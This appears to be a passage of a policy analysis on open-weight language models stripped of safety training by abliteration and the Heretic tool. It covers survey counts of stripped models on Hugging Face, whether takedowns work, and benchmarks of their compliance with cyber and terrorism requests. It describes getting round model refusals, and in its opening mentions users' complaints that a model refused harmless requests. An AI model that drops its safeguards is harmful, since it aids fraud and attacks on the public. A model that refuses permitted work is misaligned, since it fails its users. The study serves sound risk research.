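Its stated customers are security professionals who need a model to imitate an attacker. They have good reason to complain about refusals. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many users said it refused harmless requests merely because they touched on cybersecurity or biology. SC Media reports that some security firms find stripped models valuable for simulating attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

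A hosted service is in one respect less permissive than a download, because an operator can again restrict how people use the model. The start-up says its models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and it offers customers a moderation layer for setting their own limits. It could also keep records and close accounts. When SC Media wrote about it, however, the start-up had not introduced robust identity checks and was still working on ways to prevent violent uses.

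An AI marketplace described by 10a Labs was already in this business, selling stripped models alongside mainstream ones at prices starting at 20 cents per million input tokens. It had commissioned one of the stripped models from a well-known hobbyist producer. Another was made with Heretic, which had been released a few months earlier.

*Guardrails Under Test*, published in July 2026, warned that a frontier model stripped of its safety training could be run as a hosted service "from a permissive jurisdiction". The Palo Alto start-up's service appeared about a month later, but in California, and its model may not be at the frontier.

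### Whether removal works on every later model

The range of developers and countries whose models have been stripped of safety training is the most obvious evidence that the techniques don't depend on some peculiarity of Meta's training in 2023. One producer in the 10a Labs survey used Heretic on 72 families of base model in 79 days. Producers have also taken up new models as they became available. In early 2024 almost none of the newly modified models derived from Chinese models, but by the second quarter of 2025 more than half did, chiefly because Alibaba's Qwen had become so widely used.

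An upload doesn't show that the edit worked, though. 10a Labs had a language model sort the entries into categories, and a producer can label a model "uncensored" after an edit that left much of its refusal behavior in place. Direct tests of the models people share are less common. The pilot benchmark reported in *Guardrails Under Test* included two publicly downloadable models that had been edited to remove their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism.

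*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), the most direct comparison of model generations so far, examined five pairs of older and newer releases. It found that removing safety training had not become uniformly harder, because the outcome depended on the pair and not on generation alone.

That makes it hard to argue that safety training has improved and the old results no longer apply. It also counts against the claim that people have found ways to remove refusal from every later model. If some newer models keep more of their refusal than their predecessors did, a method may not work as well on the next release as it did on the last. The evidence supports the weaker claim that people have found ways to remove much of the refusal from a wide range of later models, with results that vary by model.

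The weaker form may be enough for the argument. A developer who wants to justify a release by its safety training needs some evidence that its own model is one of the resistant ones. If it is, an attacker can still switch to a model of similar ability whose safety training is easier to remove. Resistance in a single model therefore protects the public only to the extent that the model can do things its less resistant competitors cannot.

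### Very large models

Most of this evidence comes from models that fit on a single machine. The largest open-weight models, whose misuse would worry governments most, are many times bigger.

*Guardrails Under Test* reports that removing safety training becomes harder and less certain as models grow, and that at the largest scale it often damages performance. It also reports that people have done this to large open-weight systems within days of release, but does not name the systems. Its firmest example is a July 2026 study in which Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active at a time. The study shows that a trillion parameters is not in itself a defence, but not that the same work would take few resources or succeed on another model of that size.

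The article's summary, that guardrails are "probably removable for all open-weight models", is thus an extrapolation from small models and a few large ones, so "probably" is the right word. The extrapolation seems reasonable, because nobody has publicly identified a reason why refusal should become inseparable from the rest of the model in larger models, and Arditi and colleagues found no exception in the range of sizes they tested.

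A model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too large for anyone to run on home equipment. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, because it disappears once somebody with enough servers removes the model's safety training and offers access to others. The hosted services already do this with smaller models, so the barrier depends on how many organisations have the hardware and are willing to do the same with larger ones.

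Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, its successor to K2, on 27 July 2026. When *Guardrails Under Test* appeared, it was not publicly known whether K3's refusal behavior resists removal. For some uses, there may be little refusal to remove. The British and American government institutes that test AI models evaluated K3 while Moonshot was still hosting it, with its safety training intact, and found that its guardrails did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits.

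Developers are best placed to measure how much effort it takes to make a model stop refusing, since they have the hardware and know how they trained it. Adam Hadley, who wrote *Guardrails Under Test* and directs the benchmark, says he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer published an attempt to remove the model's safeguards. OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss comes closest, but OpenAI was studying how dangerous the altered model could become rather than how much effort it took to stop the refusals. The internal evaluations that Google mentioned to the Financial Times may include attempts to remove safeguards, but if so, Google has not disclosed the results.

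### A method that lasts and a tool that needs upkeep

Heretic is a program that applies the abliteration method to particular models, so it depends on details that developers change from one release to the next, such as how the layers are arranged or how the files are stored. Fafuła found that even an outdated template can cause trouble. When a new model has an unfamiliar design, Heretic may fail to load the files even when the method itself would work.

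How soon versions without safety training follow a model's release depends partly on people who keep the removal software up to date. Weidmann, the most important of them for about a year, ended development of Heretic on 28 November 2026.

Models already made with Heretic are unaffected, and existing copies of the program should keep working with the models they support. When a model with a new design is released, someone else must now adapt the program or remove the safety training by hand. Many producers who never relied on Heretic could do this, but they may not match its convenience, which drew in people with no knowledge of a model's internals. The models released in 2027 will be a fair test of how much that convenience mattered. If stripped versions keep appearing as quickly as before, others were able to replace the tool. If they take weeks instead of hours, or come only from specialists,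 then safety training looked weaker in 2026 than it was, partly because of one programmer's diligent work.

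## Stripped models on public hubs and what can be withdrawn

Hugging Face can delete a stripped model from its own site, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. There is little doubt that neither those copies nor the methods for making them can be recalled. Deletion may still reduce harm, though it is unclear by how much. It makes a stripped model harder to get, because people have to hunt for a copy or make their own instead of finding one with a simple search, and a model that nobody runs any more does little damage. Most of the evidence on how many copies there are, who makes them and what would be left after a takedown comes from two surveys of Hugging Face.

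### The 10a Labs survey

The 10a Labs survey covers January 2024 to early March 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific producers had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories, each a page that holds a model's files. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected 30% as false matches.

That left 12,360 repositories. GPT-5 classed 3,471 of them as original stripped models and 8,164 as redistributions. Another 547 were merges, which blend a stripped model with other models, and 178 were datasets that it labelled malicious. These are counts of repositories, so a model uploaded twice counts twice.

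Redistributors shrink a stripped model's files by storing the weights at lower numerical precision. There are on average 2.4 redistributions for every original, but they are spread very unevenly. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 redistributions by other people, more than nine per original. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9, and many of the remaining originals may never have been copied.

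The people who produce stripped models are mostly not the people who copy them. 10a Labs identified at least 1,011 redistributors alongside the 1,055 or more producers, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Production is scattered, with 61% of producers publishing a single stripped model and the 22 most active making 31% of the originals. Redistribution is far more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of all copies. The largest made 2,905, using a partly automated process and a public request system with roughly 3,000 discussions. No one appears to coordinate this. Redistributors copy what producers have made public, including commercial work. Community accounts made 73 copies of the model that an AI marketplace had commissioned from a hobbyist, and the marketplace cannot withdraw those copies.

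Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the remaining four and a half months of the period. Excluding models identified as made with Heretic, the later figure is roughly 155 a month, so the tool does not seem to explain the whole increase. It may explain more than these figures suggest, though, because the descriptions of 21% of the originals gave no sign of the technique, and another 17% pointed to abliteration but not to a particular tool.

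The survey's main weakness is its classification. GPT-5 judged each repository once, nobody compared its decisions with a human's, and 10a Labs did not measure how many stripped models it missed or how many ordinary ones it wrongly included. The totals could be wrong by a wide margin. The trend and the concentration are more reliable, because classification errors alone would produce the trend only if they changed in November 2025, and the concentration only if they mainly involved three accounts. The survey also covers only Hugging Face and leaves out the Chinese hub ModelScope, private repositories and direct downloads, so its totals are not worldwide counts.

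### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched the code-hosting site GitHub for applications that use stripped models. From 44,705 candidates, it identified 1,643 that include such a model, recommend one or use one by default. General chatbots made up 37% of these. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each, and most of the rest were for sexual role-play, fiction, coding and other specialised purposes.

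The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before Heretic set off the surge in new models, so that surge cannot have caused the acceleration. 10a Labs links it instead to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, with a library of ready-packaged models. By mid-2025 the library had matured, and a developer could add a stripped model to an application with one command.

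A chatbot developer needs one model that installs reliably on other people's machines, so another stripped model on Hugging Face is of little use if it comes only as large files in an awkward format. The installation instructions of 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. A single family of stripped models, available in Ollama by default, is used in 30% of the applications. Some developers spare users from installing anything, and 110 applications mention the messaging service Telegram, where people can use a stripped model by writing to a bot.

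This explanation rests on timing, and 10a Labs does not compare its count with the growth of AI applications in general in 2025, which might show a similar curve. GitHub's search also returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the survey probably missed many applications in languages other than English.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include material that is merely distasteful. Only nine repositories were dedicated malware generators. 10a Labs classed the remaining 75% as "ambiguous" because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

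Most of the applications seem to have attracted little interest. GitHub users can bookmark a project by giving it a star, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. More than a third of those stars went to 109 applications that use one producer's models. The 25% figure, which comes from a classifier nobody has checked, is therefore a rough measure of what programmers set out to build and gives little indication of how many people used the results.

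### A second survey, with tests

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to 9 September 2025. That is more than twice the number of originals that 10a Labs found with six more months of data, but his count doesn't separate originals from redistributions, so it is better compared with 10a Labs' total of 12,360 repositories. He also included models from before 2024 and used "roleplay" as a keyword, which catches models tuned for interactive fiction that may still refuse requests as before. He filtered the results by model type, keeping those that generate text, whereas 10a Labs used GPT-5 to judge whether each repository concerned the removal of safety training.

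Other counts use different definitions. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 models, including some base models that never had safety training. In a May 2026 report published by WXXI News, NPR reported over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a July figure of more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic. Uploaders choose their own tags, which may explain why these later figures are lower than the survey totals. By every count, stripped models are a very small part of the hub, which hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026 according to the technology watchdog AI Forensics (2026). Even the 12,360 repositories in the 10a Labs survey are only about 0.4% of that total.

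Unlike 10a Labs, Sokhansanj ran some of the models. He gave 20 modified models and five unmodified ones the same 50 requests, on subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations. Almost none of the requests included a jailbreak attempt. He avoided the standard public test sets because the makers of stripped models might have trained on them. The modified models had an average compliance rate of 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. Only 0.6% of the modified models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense.

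The difference is large enough to show that models labeled "uncensored" on their pages usually do refuse less. Compliance was lowest on requests for biased or discriminatory material, some modified models still refused a fair number of requests, and model size had no consistent effect. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of requests; without it, the average for that group would have been about 14%. The rates count partial as well as full compliance, and nobody scored whether the answers would have worked.

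The 80.0% is an average for these 20 models, not an estimate for all 8,608 repositories. Sokhansanj chose one model from each family, favouring large and recent releases, rather than sampling at random. In an earlier draft of his paper, he reported 74.1%, the figure 10a Labs cites.

GPT-5 graded the answers here too, but Sokhansanj checked its grading. He labelled 300 responses himself for whether the model had complied, and GPT-5's labels matched his in 99.7% of cases. Labels from Meta's Llama 3.3, which he also considered as a judge, matched in only 68.3%. Recognising a refusal is probably easier than deciding from a short description whether someone has removed a model's safety training, so his result doesn't show that the 10a Labs classification is reliable. It does show that results can depend heavily on the choice of automatic judge, and that checking a judge takes little work.

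### Why downloads are not users

The repositories in Sokhansanj's survey had 43.1 million recorded downloads. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model with seven billion parameters, had 38.4 million by itself.

Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository but publishes nothing about who made them. Repeat downloads inflate the total, as do hobbyists who try many models and keep none. But a company can run a stripped model for thousands of customers after downloading it once, and the total leaves out people who get a model through Ollama or another hub. Hugging Face also had no download count for 837 of the repositories. Nobody can therefore work out from the 43.1 million downloads how many people use these models, or even whether the number is closer to thousands or millions.

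Downloads are more useful for comparing accounts, and they are even more concentrated than repositories. The top 20 accounts hosted 54% of the repositories and received 85.8% of the downloads, with the top five receiving 60.6%.

Download data are contradictory on whether people prefer original models or compressed copies. Sokhansanj reports that repositories with compressed models made up 47.5% of the total but drew only 10.1% of downloads, which would suggest that redistribution matters less than 10a Labs believes. Yet the largest redistributor in the 10a Labs survey, which compresses models, is also the largest account in his, with 21.5% of all downloads. He inferred compression from tags and file names and set aside a third of the repositories because this information was missing or unclear, so the 10.1% figure is probably too low.

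### What there is to recall

"Recall" can refer to the original weights, knowledge of the method, a tool that applies it, or the stripped copies, and each presents a different problem.

The original weights, from which stripped versions are made, stay in circulation even if the developer takes down its own page. A hub that deletes every stripped version of a model but keeps the original still supplies everything needed to make another, except the method.

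Hosts cannot withdraw knowledge of abliteration. Enough people now understand the method that it would survive the loss of every file connected with it.

A tool such as Heretic is easier to lose, because it may stop working with new models now that Weidmann no longer maintains it, and hosts can remove its code from their sites. According to the NPR report published by WXXI News, Weidmann was working in May 2026 to keep the tool available in case hubs took down abliterated models. Without Heretic, stripping would be left to the more skilled producers, as it was before November 2025.

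Stripped copies are stored on Hugging Face, Ollama, other hubs and an unknown number of private computers. Deleting them from a popular site does not remove the copies stored elsewhere, but it can reduce access a good deal, because people with no technical skill have practically no way to get a copy from a stranger's computer.

Anyone who has a model's original weights and knows how to strip them can remake a deleted copy, and a working tool cuts the job to minutes. Taking down stripped copies therefore hinders casual users rather more than skilled people, who can easily make their own. To stop people from making new copies of an existing model, someone would have to withdraw its original weights or the knowledge of how to strip it, and nobody can withdraw either.

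### A takedown worked through

If Hugging Face closed the three accounts that made 52% of the redistributions, and all their copies disappeared, 4,205 copies would be gone. According to 10a Labs, the accounts made 2,905, 936 and 364 copies.

8,164 − 4,205 = 3,959 redistributions remaining

The 3,471 originals would also remain, for a total of 7,430 repositories, along with nearly all of the merges and datasets. Any of the other thousand or so redistributors could compress the originals again.

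Taking down the three accounts would not necessarily remove half the models available in convenient form, because several accounts often package the same original in different formats. Few models would become harder to install if the three accounts mostly copied models that others had also copied, but thousands might if they were usually the only ones to copy a model. 10a Labs does not report how much the accounts overlap, so the effect on a typical user could be anywhere from trivial to considerable.

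After 10a Labs collected its survey data, the account with 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed it. It writes that the account's work survives in downstream copies, which is plausible, but does not count them. A follow-up on those 936 models would be the most direct test of its claim that redistribution makes stripped models permanent.

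If a hub took the more drastic step of deleting all 12,360 repositories in one day, producers would need a little over ten months to publish as many originals as they had lost. This assumes that they continued to publish 338 originals a month and that the hub allowed it. A standing policy of removing stripped models would do more than a single purge, because producers would lose the place where people find their work.

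They might then move elsewhere, as people who share image models have done. Civitai, a hub for such models, banned models that depict real people after pressure from payment companies. Its users had some warning, organised on the chat service Discord and saved what they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban did not remove the copies users had saved, but if Hugging Face had also refused them, users would have had to host them on a site with fewer visitors.

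### Whether concentration gives hosts leverage

10a Labs identifies redistribution as the bottleneck in the supply of stripped models, and concludes that action against redistributors would affect more of what is available than the same amount of action against producers. Closing three accounts would remove 52% of redistributions, while closing the accounts of the 22 most productive producers would remove only 31% of originals. A host that acted against five accounts would interrupt the source of most recorded downloads. Replacement accounts would start without the followers, search results and links in other people's instructions that lead users to the existing ones.

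Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can strip a model's safety training themselves. But he told Stokel-Walker that there is still a gap between that and distributing such models without restriction on a mass scale. This is the best argument for takedowns, and it holds even if copies already downloaded can't be recalled. It assumes that many people would misuse a stripped model they could easily download but wouldn't bother to make one.

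Acting against the leading redistributors would probably achieve less than the percentages suggest. They are large because they have automated a routine conversion, and others can automate it too. Closing whole accounts would also remove many models unrelated to stripping. The account with 364 copies has published more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs puts the stripped share at 6%, though the survey's own numbers give a little over 1%. A host could delete only the stripped files, but it would first have to identify them, and 10a Labs needed an unproven classifier to do that.

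If 43% of the applications rely on Ollama for installation, Ollama could affect new applications more by dropping stripped models from its library than Hugging Face could by purging them from its hub. Existing installations would keep running in both cases.

Another reply to the premise is that a model can remain available permanently without remaining important. A weak model from 2023 is mostly of historical interest, even if its copies can't be deleted. People abandon old models when better ones appear, and those who make stripped models follow the market. In Sokhansanj's data, Qwen's share of the repositories rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and the share of Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%.

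Users switch models more slowly than producers release new stripped ones, however. Two hacking tools that one programmer has on GitHub, for example, both run on a stripped version of Mixtral, a model the French company Mistral released in December 2023. A programmer has little reason to replace a model that works, and many harmful tasks do not need the latest one. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent email today will still be able to write it in 2030. When people do switch, they usually choose a more capable model, and at present that model often has a stripped version too. Obsolescence therefore reduces the importance of particular copies but not of the supply as a whole. It would help a developer's case only if later models were harder to strip, or if the people who strip models stopped keeping up with new releases.

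### Hugging Face's rules and how it applied them in 2026

Hugging Face's content policy restricts content by purpose and does not ban stripped models as such. The wording recorded in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, an independent archive of companies' terms, covers content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Weidmann, quoted by Stokel-Walker, says abliteration turns a model into "an answering machine". A model stripped of its refusals will write malicious code if a user asks, but it will also summarise a novel, and it is far from obvious that anyone designed it to write malicious code.

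Another, stricter clause requires uploaders to take appropriate steps, before they publish anything, to minimise the risk that others will use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* lists this as a rule for Australian users. Read literally, the clause is hard to reconcile with publishing a model edited to answer everything, wherever the uploader lives.

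A general clause in Hugging Face's existing rules also lets the company moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances. The guiding value is consent, a principle that the company's *Announcing our new Community Policy* set out in 2023. ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria or procedure for using this power. The company can remove content from the hub's rankings, disable access to it, delete it or close the account. Unranking stripped models would make them harder to come across while leaving them available to researchers who know what they want. There is no public evidence that the company has done this.

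The text is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas recorded no change to it between May and late October 2026. The same rules therefore applied to the year's decisions, which are hard to reconcile. In early October Hugging Face took down a stripped version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose uploader had marketed it for offensive cyber operations. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts advertised models for offensive security work, and the makers of one said that it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others.

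Hugging Face may have acted on a complaint about that one model and not looked for others. Its handling of image tools in the previous year fits that explanation. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company removed some, but not all, of the models in the article after Transformer sent it links to them. A spokesperson encouraged people to report such content but did not say whether the company was searching for it.

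Image tools were still a problem a year later. A letter to Hugging Face from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, dated 30 July, cites a finding by AI Forensics that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools on the site readily undressed a photograph of a clothed woman. These tools are a different problem from stripped language models, but they are a fair indication of how thoroughly the company enforces its rules, because they were easy to find in its own rankings and the case against them was much clearer than the case against a general-purpose model that no longer refuses requests.

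If the October removal reflects a rule, the rule seems to be about how uploaders describe a model. Two stripped versions of GLM-5.3 can have almost the same abilities, but the one that was removed had "offensive cyber" in its name. Enforcing the policy this way may do some good by discouraging uploaders from openly advertising to criminals, but they can easily keep a stripped model online by giving it a less explicit name.

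## Whether stripped models add to real harm

The argument's fourth premise is that stripped models add to harm. The evidence is strongest for sexual images of real people, where the output itself is the injury, and weakest for biological weapons, where a person who gets an answer still has most of the work left to do. Most studies count stripped models or measure what they will answer. Very few look at what people did with the answers or what they would have done without them.

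### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk, the harm that open models add compared with existing technology, closed models or some other stated alternative. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions.

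They applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and judged six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but none could show by itself that open models had increased the risk.

How much harm stripped models add depends heavily on the alternative they are compared with. Someone who can't get a stripped model can use a search engine, or ask an ordinary chatbot and lie about the reason. If the chatbot answers, stripping has added very little, even if AI as a whole has added a lot.

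### A worked example

For a harm that either succeeds or fails, the basic calculation is:

additional successes = people who would attempt the harm × share who would use a stripped model × added chance of success over the next best source

Suppose 1,000 people a year would attempt some crime, 20% of them would use a stripped model, and the model would raise their chance of success from 10% to 15%. Stripped models would then lead to ten more successful crimes a year (1,000 × 0.20 × 0.05). These numbers and the variations in the table are hypothetical.

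| Situation | People attempting | Share using a stripped model | Added chance of success | Additional successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1,000 | 20% | 5 points | 10 |
| Ordinary chatbots help nearly as much | 1,000 | 20% | 1 point | 2 |
| Few people bother with stripped models | 1,000 | 2% | 5 points | 1 |
| A common crime, slight advantage | 100,000 | 20% | 1 point | 200 |
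| A very rare crime | 5 | 20% | 5 points | 0.05 |

A slight advantage in a common crime such as fraud can produce far more victims than a large advantage in a rare one. For the very rare crime in the table, the increase is one additional success every 20 years, which would be negligible for a burglary but not for an attack that could kill thousands. An analyst comparing different harms also has to estimate the damage from each success.

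The formula leaves out people who would not have tried without the model. If 20 such people tried because of a stripped model, each with a 15% chance of success, that would add three successes on average. The whole 15% counts for them, not only the improvement over a search engine.

Nobody has reliable values for every factor for any kind of harm. A compliance rate is evidence about only one factor, the added chance of success. It is weak evidence because a model that complies may give a wrong answer, and a correct answer may be available elsewhere.

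### Sexual images

Kapoor and colleagues examined two harms in detail and judged the marginal risk considerable for one of them, sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. But open image models let people fine-tune a model on a particular person, and once somebody had shared the result, others with no expertise could make as many images of that person as they liked. Many of these models run on a laptop or even a phone. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents and call the harm clear and demonstrated.

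A stripped model greatly increases an offender's chance of successfully making images of child sexual abuse, because nothing difficult remains once the model has produced the image. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that such AI-generated images may overwhelm law enforcement.

This is good evidence that altered open models add to harm, but only indirect evidence about the effect of removing refusals. People who adapt image models in this way mostly teach them something new, such as a face, whereas stripping a chatbot only removes a restraint. In both cases, the developer can no longer enforce any guardrails. Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to stop general image models from spreading, but that action against specially tailored models and against the images themselves is feasible and warranted.

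Stripped language models also play a part in sexual exploitation. Lin and colleagues traced an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users to two stripped models, which the operator had renamed. Reporters had found that the service offered scenarios involving child sexual abuse. The operator prohibited these and had begun deleting them, but some users disguised theirs. On at least 183 accounts, users said they paid for membership. This is one of the few cases in which researchers have linked particular stripped models to a substantial number of users. Lin and colleagues did not establish how many of those users sought abusive material, or whether any went on to harm a child.

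### Cybercrime

Although Lin and colleagues set out to study cybercrime, most of what they found was sexual role-play and fiction. They identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models and classed 43 of them as offering malicious services. Only ten of the 43 offered help with hacking or malicious code, while 37 offered erotic role-play. Among 229 open-source applications on GitHub, they classed 14 as malicious, all of them for role-play or storytelling. Much of this material is unpleasant, but a good part of it may be legal fiction for adults. (10a Labs, with a broader definition and a later sample, classed 25% of applications as malicious.)

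Lin and colleagues also examined 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that concerned uncensored models. About 20 promoted applications, and in the rest, experienced users explained how to set up a private one. The researchers searched for the names of known models, so they would have missed sellers who concealed what they were using. Their figures are evidence of supply and interest, but they do not measure victims or losses.

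Even customers of such services do not necessarily use a stripped model. Of the 52 web applications, 71% also offered closed models or open ones with their safety training intact. At least two chatbots advertised to criminals reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early base model that never had safety training.

In September 2026 the security company Sophos found an uncensored AI service for sale by subscription on a hacking forum (Markovic, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, 2026). The seller offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude, which suggests that many criminals would otherwise use jailbroken commercial chatbots. In an NPR report published by WXXI News, a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. If a jailbreak already works, a stripped model mainly saves these people time and spares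 them the risk of losing an account. That may be worth paying for, but it adds less to harm than a new ability would.

Much ordinary fraud doesn't require a stripped model, because the requests look legitimate. A request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice doesn't show that the invoice is false. Stripping matters more when the request itself reveals the crime, as a request for ransomware does.

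Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in the other harm they examined, automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had automated the search with open models. But their judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions need checking against what open models can do now.

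### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The added chance of success depends partly on how capable the best open models are. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models on cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute found that recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

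The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, which measure particular skills, and on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on a simulated corporate network. A full attempt on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the Anthropic models that performed similarly.

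Estimates from late 2026 of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary with what is measured. On a cyber index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. On general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind as of 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

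The gap may soon widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open models, could fall as much as nine months behind. It cites tighter American controls on renting advanced chips and new defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The nine-month figure is a forecast, however, and most measured gaps are between three and seven months.

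UK AISI describes the gap of a few months between the best closed models and open-weight models as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. The gap therefore delays added harm but does not prevent it. How much the delay helps depends on whether defenders repair their systems in that time.

The most informative test of a large open model is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institutes gave Kimi K3 a simulated 32-step corporate attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.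 The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The leading models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws.

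The difference may be smaller for a criminal than it is in these scores. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most they could do, but a customer using the public versions would face those safeguards. K3 attempted exploits even with its safety training intact. UK AISI similarly found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts.

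If a model already helps with cyberattacks, removing its safety training adds little harm in that field, and any extra harm comes from the release of the weights. This weakens the claim that stripped models add to real harm. But it does not help a developer justify a release by its safety training, because that training was not preventing the harm.

### Terrorism

The best evidence on terrorism comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. In a 2026 pilot study, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 23 open-weight and four closed models. Two of the open-weight models were stripped versions from public hubs. The questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation has catalogued. Each model got one attempt at each question, with no jailbreak or follow-up.

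The stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, but the others were also far from secure. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% supplied the content after a warning or an apology. The models complied 17% of the time when the user announced a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user made the same technical request but claimed to be a researcher.

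A terrorist can claim to be a researcher, so the advantage of a stripped model is closer to the difference between 42% and roughly 95% than to that between 17% and 95%. It would shrink further if the person rephrased the question or tried several models. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with around two thirds of those about operational security and planning, so stripping could add less on those two subjects.

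The pilot also included a direct test of marginal risk. The organisation used software to run the equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded how far each model's answer went beyond it. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results, and nine gave content the graders judged accurate and usable. Only two models in the pilot were stripped, so at least 13 of the 15, and at least seven of the nine, were not. The results are a reason to worry about AI models, but stripping accounts for relatively little of the problem in this pilot.

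A larger second edition followed in October 2026. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, the organisation put 627 questions to 162 models and ranked 134 of them. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that open and closed models scored similarly, while abliterated models failed every time. Meta's original eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 97 out of 100 for safety, and an abliterated version scored about 3.

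The fall from 97 to 3 is expected for a model that refused reliably before it was stripped. Stripping makes the greatest difference to such models, but this one is a small model from 2024 and can usefully explain only so much. The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it.

There is little evidence that people have used stripped models to cause real harm. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, wrote in 2026 that its incident tracker had recorded more than 30 cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 different tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. He did not show that any of them involved a stripped model. Many plausibly involved ordinary commercial chatbots, since NPR reports that people have used popular chatbots with guardrails to plan mass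 violence. Even when a chatbot is linked to an attack, the attack might have succeeded without it.

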